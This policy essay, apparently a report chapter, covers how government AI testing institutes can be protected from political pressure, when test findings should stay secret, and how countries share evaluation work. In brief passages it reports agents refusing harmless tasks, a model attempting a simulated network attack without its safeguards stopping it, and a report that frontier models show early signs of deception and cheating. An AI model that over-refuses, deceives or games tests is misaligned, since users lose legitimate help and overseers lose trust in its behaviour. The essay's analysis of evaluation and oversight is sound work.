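Burns's removal is a reason to put conflict-of-interest rules in writing. His past at Anthropic was a real conflict, and a written rule would have dealt with it by having someone else oversee tests of Anthropic's models. Without such a rule, officials can accept people from companies they like and cite conflicts of interest to exclude everyone else.

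### Which safeguard stops which pressure

Each safeguard works against some kinds of pressure and does little about others.

| Safeguard | Pressure it stops | How officials or companies can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A minister closing or moving the body by announcement | Leave the top job empty, or starve the body of money |
| Fixed term for the director | Quiet dismissal after an unwelcome finding | Dismiss the director openly, or appoint a loyal one |
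| Duty to publish, with narrow exceptions | Burying or delaying a finished report | Stretch the exceptions, or stop awkward tests from starting |
| Multi-year money | Threats to next year's budget, and reliance on company gifts | Cancel the settlement after an election |
| Conflict rules | Staff favouring a past or present employer | Hint at a future job without offering one |
| Scientific board | Changes to conclusions, and weak methods | Fill the board with allies, or show it nothing |
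| Reporting to the legislature | Secret instructions | Rely on a friendly majority not to ask |

A statute can leave out a great deal, as a bill before Congress does. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, would give the American centre a legal basis for five years. It would also require NIST's usual internal review of publications and a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps.

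The draft would have prevented few of the events of 2026. It sets no term for the director and no conditions for dismissal, so the department could still have replaced Burns in his first week. The department must appoint a director within three months of the law taking effect, but has no deadline for filling later vacancies. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to, so a director under orders could withhold them. The commerce secretary, not the director, would write the yearly report.

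Like the Great American AI Act draft, the bill forbids the centre from publishing a company's information without the company's consent. Test results should belong to the testers, but a company could argue that results from a model it lent them are its own information. One more sentence in the law could settle this in the testers' favour.

In the United States, a fixed term gives the head of an agency limited protection against dismissal. In 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of two agencies that were each led by one person. A law can still require the president to give Congress written reasons, which makes a dismissal more embarrassing, but presidents may ignore such a requirement. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without the 30 days' notice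 that the law requires.

Congress could give some of the testers stronger protection by placing them in the legislative branch. For example, the president can't dismiss the head of the GAO, who serves a 15-year term. But companies might be slower to show unreleased models to an audit agency, and Congress can also defund its own experts, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

A duty to publish is probably the best value of these safeguards, because it costs almost nothing and forces anyone who wants to hold back a report to leave a record. NIST's list of the American centre's duties doesn't include publishing its results. A duty to publish works best when publication dates are announced in advance. British ministers normally see official statistics no more than 24 hours before everyone else, which leaves little time to pressure the statisticians. A testing body could likewise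 announce each report's publication date before anyone outside the team knows the findings.

Secure funding comes next, because Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by withdrawing its budget. A three-year funding settlement gives managers time to publish unpopular findings without losing the next year's salaries. A scientific board is also inexpensive, but it helps only if its members can read the drafts and say publicly when someone has changed a conclusion.

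In Britain, a short law requiring AISI to publish its findings and its director to report every year would add the most protection. Ministers can still move AISI by announcement, and although it publishes a good deal now, it does so at the present government's discretion.

### When secrecy is right

Some findings should stay secret. Instructions for breaking into a water company's systems would help criminals far more than the public. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer blocks it. Test questions lose their value if developers can train on them, and classified ones may reveal what the intelligence agencies know. Budd accepted that the security concerns were real even as he asked for publication to resume.

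But most of a report can be public without giving any of this away. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, for example, evaluators tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that powers Chrome. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. It completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. NIST published all of these results without describing how to carry out an attack.

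The report also came out four days before the deadline for Kimi K3's open-weight release, after which anyone could run it without safeguards. If scores alone were too dangerous to publish, this report should have been withheld. Security concerns therefore don't justify withholding American models' scores permanently. They do justify some delay, because foreign spies can learn from a high score which unreleased model to steal. They don't justify withholding findings about censorship, even temporarily.

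A duty to publish could treat each part of a finding differently. The periods below are suggestions, counted from the model's public release.

| Part of the finding | Normal rule | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion, and how sure the testers are | Publish on release | 30 days |
| Scores, and the limits of the test | Publish with the conclusion | 90 days |
| Ways past the safeguards | Tell the developer at once; describe the type of weakness after a fix | 180 days |
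| Working attacks, weapons instructions, classified questions | Brief cleared officials only | Permanent |

The official who wants a delay should sign for it and give the reason, in confidence, to a legislative committee. The delay should lapse unless the official renews it within the limit. If the testers think an official is hiding an embarrassment, a member of the scientific board with the right clearance should read the report and advise the committee.

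The body should also publish how many reports it held back each year, with separate counts for foreign and domestic models. If officials delayed two of 20 reports on foreign models and 15 of 20 on domestic ones, part of the difference might be because some of the domestic reports covered unreleased products, but the committee should still ask to read all 15.

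## Sharing the work between countries

When a government withholds a test report, smaller countries that rely on tests run by others can't see it either. Most countries rely on such tests, because few governments could hire 100 technical staff.

A country can safely use other countries' test software, methods, and results on general skills like programming, because these don't depend on where the testing is done. It should do its own testing where local knowledge matters. For example, other countries are unlikely to check whether a model's safeguards work in its national language, or whether its hospitals run the kind of network that a new model can attack. It also needs a few people who can read a foreign report and explain to a minister what it means for the country.

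Some duplication is worthwhile because two institutes running the same test could catch each other's mistakes. If the test takes each institute 18 person-weeks, two institutes would need 36 in total, while ten would need 180.

### The international network

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

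In December 2025, after a year of using the word "safety" in the network's name, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name is accurate, since the members had spent most of their time on how to measure models. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the work mainly as a way to build public trust, so that more people adopt AI.

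The first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in late 2024, showed that institutes can get different results from the same test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). On school maths problems, the Americans scored the model at 96.4% and the Singaporeans at 89.9%. The teams then shared their code, read each other's transcripts, and traced the gap to different limits on the model's reasoning and to how their software picked out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

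The same model scored 73.3 on a reading test when Britain ran it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 82.7 when the United States did. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had put more work into their instructions, and nobody had made a mistake. An official who saw only the British and American scores might have thought they came from two different models.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

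The third tested AI agents, and about 70 people contributed. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led:

1. The teams collected 156 tasks in English, mostly from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud.
2. They translated the tasks, and the simulated tools the agents would use, into eight other languages.
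3. Singapore ran two models on every task, once each.
4. Two other models marked the results, and so did people fluent in each language.

The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in 23%. These figures understate how safe the models were, because an agent was also marked as failing if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in one of these ways.

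The teams ran into several problems. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool stopped working. Markers disagreed about whether an agent could safely send someone's personal data to a doctor. The marking models' ratings differed from the human markers' on roughly a quarter of tasks, usually because the models were too lenient. The models classed one task, moving money out of stolen accounts, as harmless.

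The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, before counting translation errors. A gap of a few points between languages is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

Britain led the other part, on cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. AISI later found that stronger models gained a lot from larger limits, so a small body that copied the exercise's 2.5 million limit would now underestimate what those models can do.

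The teams learned a lot about testing from these exercises but produced few warnings that a minister could use. The exercises relied on public benchmarks. The United States is also missing from the published participant lists for the second and third exercises.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide explains how outside testers should choose benchmarks, get the best performance from a model, keep logs and make results comparable. The members plan further guidance, especially on agents. They have agreed that testers should state their purpose and check transcripts even when money is short, but what testers should share is an open question, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

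At the end of 2026, the network is a forum for members to work on methods, while smaller groups do more of the joint testing. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together, and Singapore and South Korea examined whether agents leak data during routine tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*.

### Five smaller institutes

Published budgets for the smaller institutes are patchy, and staff numbers are harder still to find.

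| Country | Published money | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024; another C$50 million announced in June 2026 | Research grants, work on AI-generated content, tests in Farsi and Telugu |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | Research on how AI agents affect one another |
| Singapore | US$37 million to set up its host centre in 2022; no current figure | Leadership of joint tests, free test software |
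| South Korea | No figure | Experiments on test settings and model size |
| Kenya | No figure | Fraud tasks, tests in Kiswahili |

Canada pays other organisations to do most of the research. Its institute is an office in the innovation ministry that funds academics through the research organisation CIFAR and directs projects at the National Research Council, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. That is about a quarter of the institute's average annual budget at the time. The new C$50 million, reported in Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*, is partly for evaluating models.

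Australia's institute opened in June 2026. It had A$3.5 million (just under £2 million) for its first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. Andrew Charlton, the responsible assistant minister, said in *AI Safety Forum* that it was testing frontier models with technical partners within a month. He said its team included people who had worked at AISI and Google DeepMind, and that agreements with Britain and Canada gave it access to their testing methods.

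One critic, Chaney (2026), suggests in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that the institute receive A$100 million a year, over 13 times its present average. Another, the legal scholar Henry Fraser, wants it to have greater independence and stronger powers to hold companies accountable. In November the government proposed a separate AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

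A small team can add to shared research, as South Korea's did in the third joint test. Its researchers ran one model at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, and repeated each setting five times. They found that temperature had no significant effect on safety, so other teams can spend less time testing it, at least for similar models.

### Choosing what to borrow

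The cheapest option is to rely on published results. Three people could read them and brief ministers for perhaps £450,000 a year. But few published tests cover the country's own language, and officials would get no warning from them about a model that another government has tested in secret.

Using free test software adds little cost. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot both let a new team start without building its own system. But if every institute uses the same software, any bugs will affect them all. The teams in the first joint test used both tools, and a small body could do the same for a sample of its work. It should also write some private test questions.

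Specialising gives a small country something to trade. Kenya's work in Kiswahili is useful in Tanzania too, and a country with a large shipping or banking industry could build tests that bigger institutes lack.

Sending two people to a larger institute for a year would cost about £300,000. They would learn things that no guide contains, such as how to tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a broken test. The body has to manage without them while they are away, and the host's vetting rules may keep them off the most useful work. A written promise of a job on their return would reduce the risk of losing them.

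Countries can also pool money. Canada put C$1 million into AISI's alignment research fund, according to the Government of Canada (2025). That is about 2% of the fund's £27 million, and a share that small gives Canada a connection to the work but little control over it. Five neighbouring countries with £3 million each could instead run one body of 75 people, large enough for separate cyber and biology teams. They would first have to agree who sees an alarming result and who may act on it, and each would still need someone at home to advise its ministers.

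A new body should probably start by using published results and free software, then choose a specialty within a year. Regional pooling could achieve more, but it takes longer to negotiate.

### Fifteen people and £3 million

The costs here are assumptions. The nearest published comparison for a body of this size is Australia's, which has an average budget of roughly £4 million a year.

| Item | Cost a year |
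|---|---|
| 10 technical staff at £150,000 each | £1.50 million |
| 5 others (director, policy, operations) at £90,000 each | £0.45 million |
| Computing | £0.40 million |
| Translators, outside experts and contracts | £0.35 million |
| Secondments, travel and equipment | £0.15 million |
| Reserve | £0.15 million |
| Total | £3.00 million |

At IFP's figure of about £260,000 per post, the staff alone would cost £3.9 million. The plan works only if a host agency provides the premises, payroll and security, and if local salaries are lower than AISI's.

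Ten technical staff working 44 weeks provide 440 person-weeks a year. The director might divide them like this:

| Work | Person-weeks |
|---|---|
| Full tests of six released models in the national language or chosen sector | 108 |
| Writing and replacing test questions | 130 |
| Advising departments | 80 |
| One joint test with other institutes | 40 |
| Repeating two foreign results as a check | 36 |
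| Emergencies, training and empty posts | 46 |

This team could also run cyber ranges that other institutes had built. A hundred runs at Zero Energy's median of $168 per run would cost about £12,500. In most years the team could not build such a range itself, because that would occupy four of its ten technical staff for five months.

The team also couldn't test every important model before release. Even if the developers agreed, testing eight models for four dangers would take 576 person-weeks, more than the team has in a year. It couldn't staff an emergency desk either, since keeping one person on duty at all hours takes five or six people.

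France's institute has published advice, summarised by UK AISI, for testers with few resources. Testers should first settle which decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then run light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. If a light test takes two person-weeks and one model in three then needs a full test taking another 18, a team could cover 12 models in 96 person-weeks. Full tests of six models would take 108. A light test should use few tasks but generous token limits, or testers will pass dangerous models as harmless.

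### The International AI Safety Report

A small country can get an overview of the science from the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist. Britain commissioned the series after the Bletchley Park summit, and AISI and Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, provide its secretariat. British taxpayers therefore pay part of the cost, and employers presumably pay for much of the experts' time.

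Canada used an early edition as the first roadmap for its institute's research programme, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). This saved the new institute months of debate over priorities. Charlton used the 2026 edition to justify Australian research on alignment, citing its finding that frontier models show early signs of deception and cheating.

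The report reviews existing evidence, so a minister can't use it to learn about a model released last week. Its dependence on Britain is also a weakness. A United Nations scientific panel on AI has now reported too, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Governments may come to ask whether they need both. The UN panel has a broader claim to speak for the world because it answers to the whole UN, but its members may find it harder to agree on blunt conclusions.

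### China and the G20

The network has no Chinese member, and researchers handle most public contact with Chinese institutes. For example, the readiness assessment of 24 countries came from a project whose leaders work at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Cambridge. Contributors included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution.

Qiao and colleagues propose that countries coordinate their safety tests, check whether developers keep their commitments, and report incidents to one another. They leave out military AI and state that their conclusions represent no country's position, so these are not the Chinese government's proposals. Singapore provides another meeting place. Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, supported the research conference Singapore hosted in 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private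 sector AI testing firms* (2026).

A joint test with a Chinese institute could copy the network's first exercise. Both sides would run the same public questions on the same open-weight model and compare methods without sharing secrets. Sceptics could fairly object that skill in testing also helps a rival build better models, which is a good reason to start by testing safeguards and leave out hacking.

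Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 gives it a way to reach Chinese officials. Burnham told MPs that his advisers expect the decisive choices about AI to be made in this period, and called AISI a "global asset", according to Byrne's transcript. He said Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and presented his four principles as the start of a conversation.

All of the network's ten members except Singapore and Kenya also belong to the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, countries outside the network. Britain could therefore prepare technical methods through the network and seek political support for them through the G20, provided it invites Singapore and Kenya to the G20 discussions.

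The G20 works by consensus, which tends to produce uncontroversial wording. A useful Manchester Compact would name an official in each country to receive incident reports and set a deadline for passing on serious ones. It would also need to help countries without testers, since they cannot carry out independent verification themselves.

### What can go wrong

Secrecy limits what any large group can share. A government that receives intelligence normally needs the sender's permission to pass it on. Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. That approach works for published reports, but close allies will probably share urgent warnings in pairs, and Kenya may hear later than Canada. Members could reduce the delay by agreeing to send short warnings that give instructions without the reasons, such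 as telling hospitals to install a particular software update within two days.

Companies may also limit access by showing an unreleased model to only one or two governments. A small country can't easily make a company include it, but it can ask a larger institute to run its tests. For example, Kenya could send AISI 50 fraud tasks in Kiswahili and get back the scores and a description of the failures. The developer would have to agree, so when institutes with early access next negotiate, they should ask for permission to run other countries' tests and share results with named partners.

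Institutes can also cut back or suspend work that other countries depend on. In 2026 the American centre reduced its public reports, and AISI temporarily lost early access to some models and suspended its riskiest cyber tests. A country that relied on either would have had gaps that its own officials could not fix. If AISI closed, Inspect would remain available because anyone can keep a copy, but someone else would have to maintain it.

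A small body should therefore take important results from at least two institutes and reproduce a few itself. Once a year, its director could run a drill in which staff work for a week without one partner's tools, data and advice. The drill would show which tasks the body can't yet do alone and most needs to learn.
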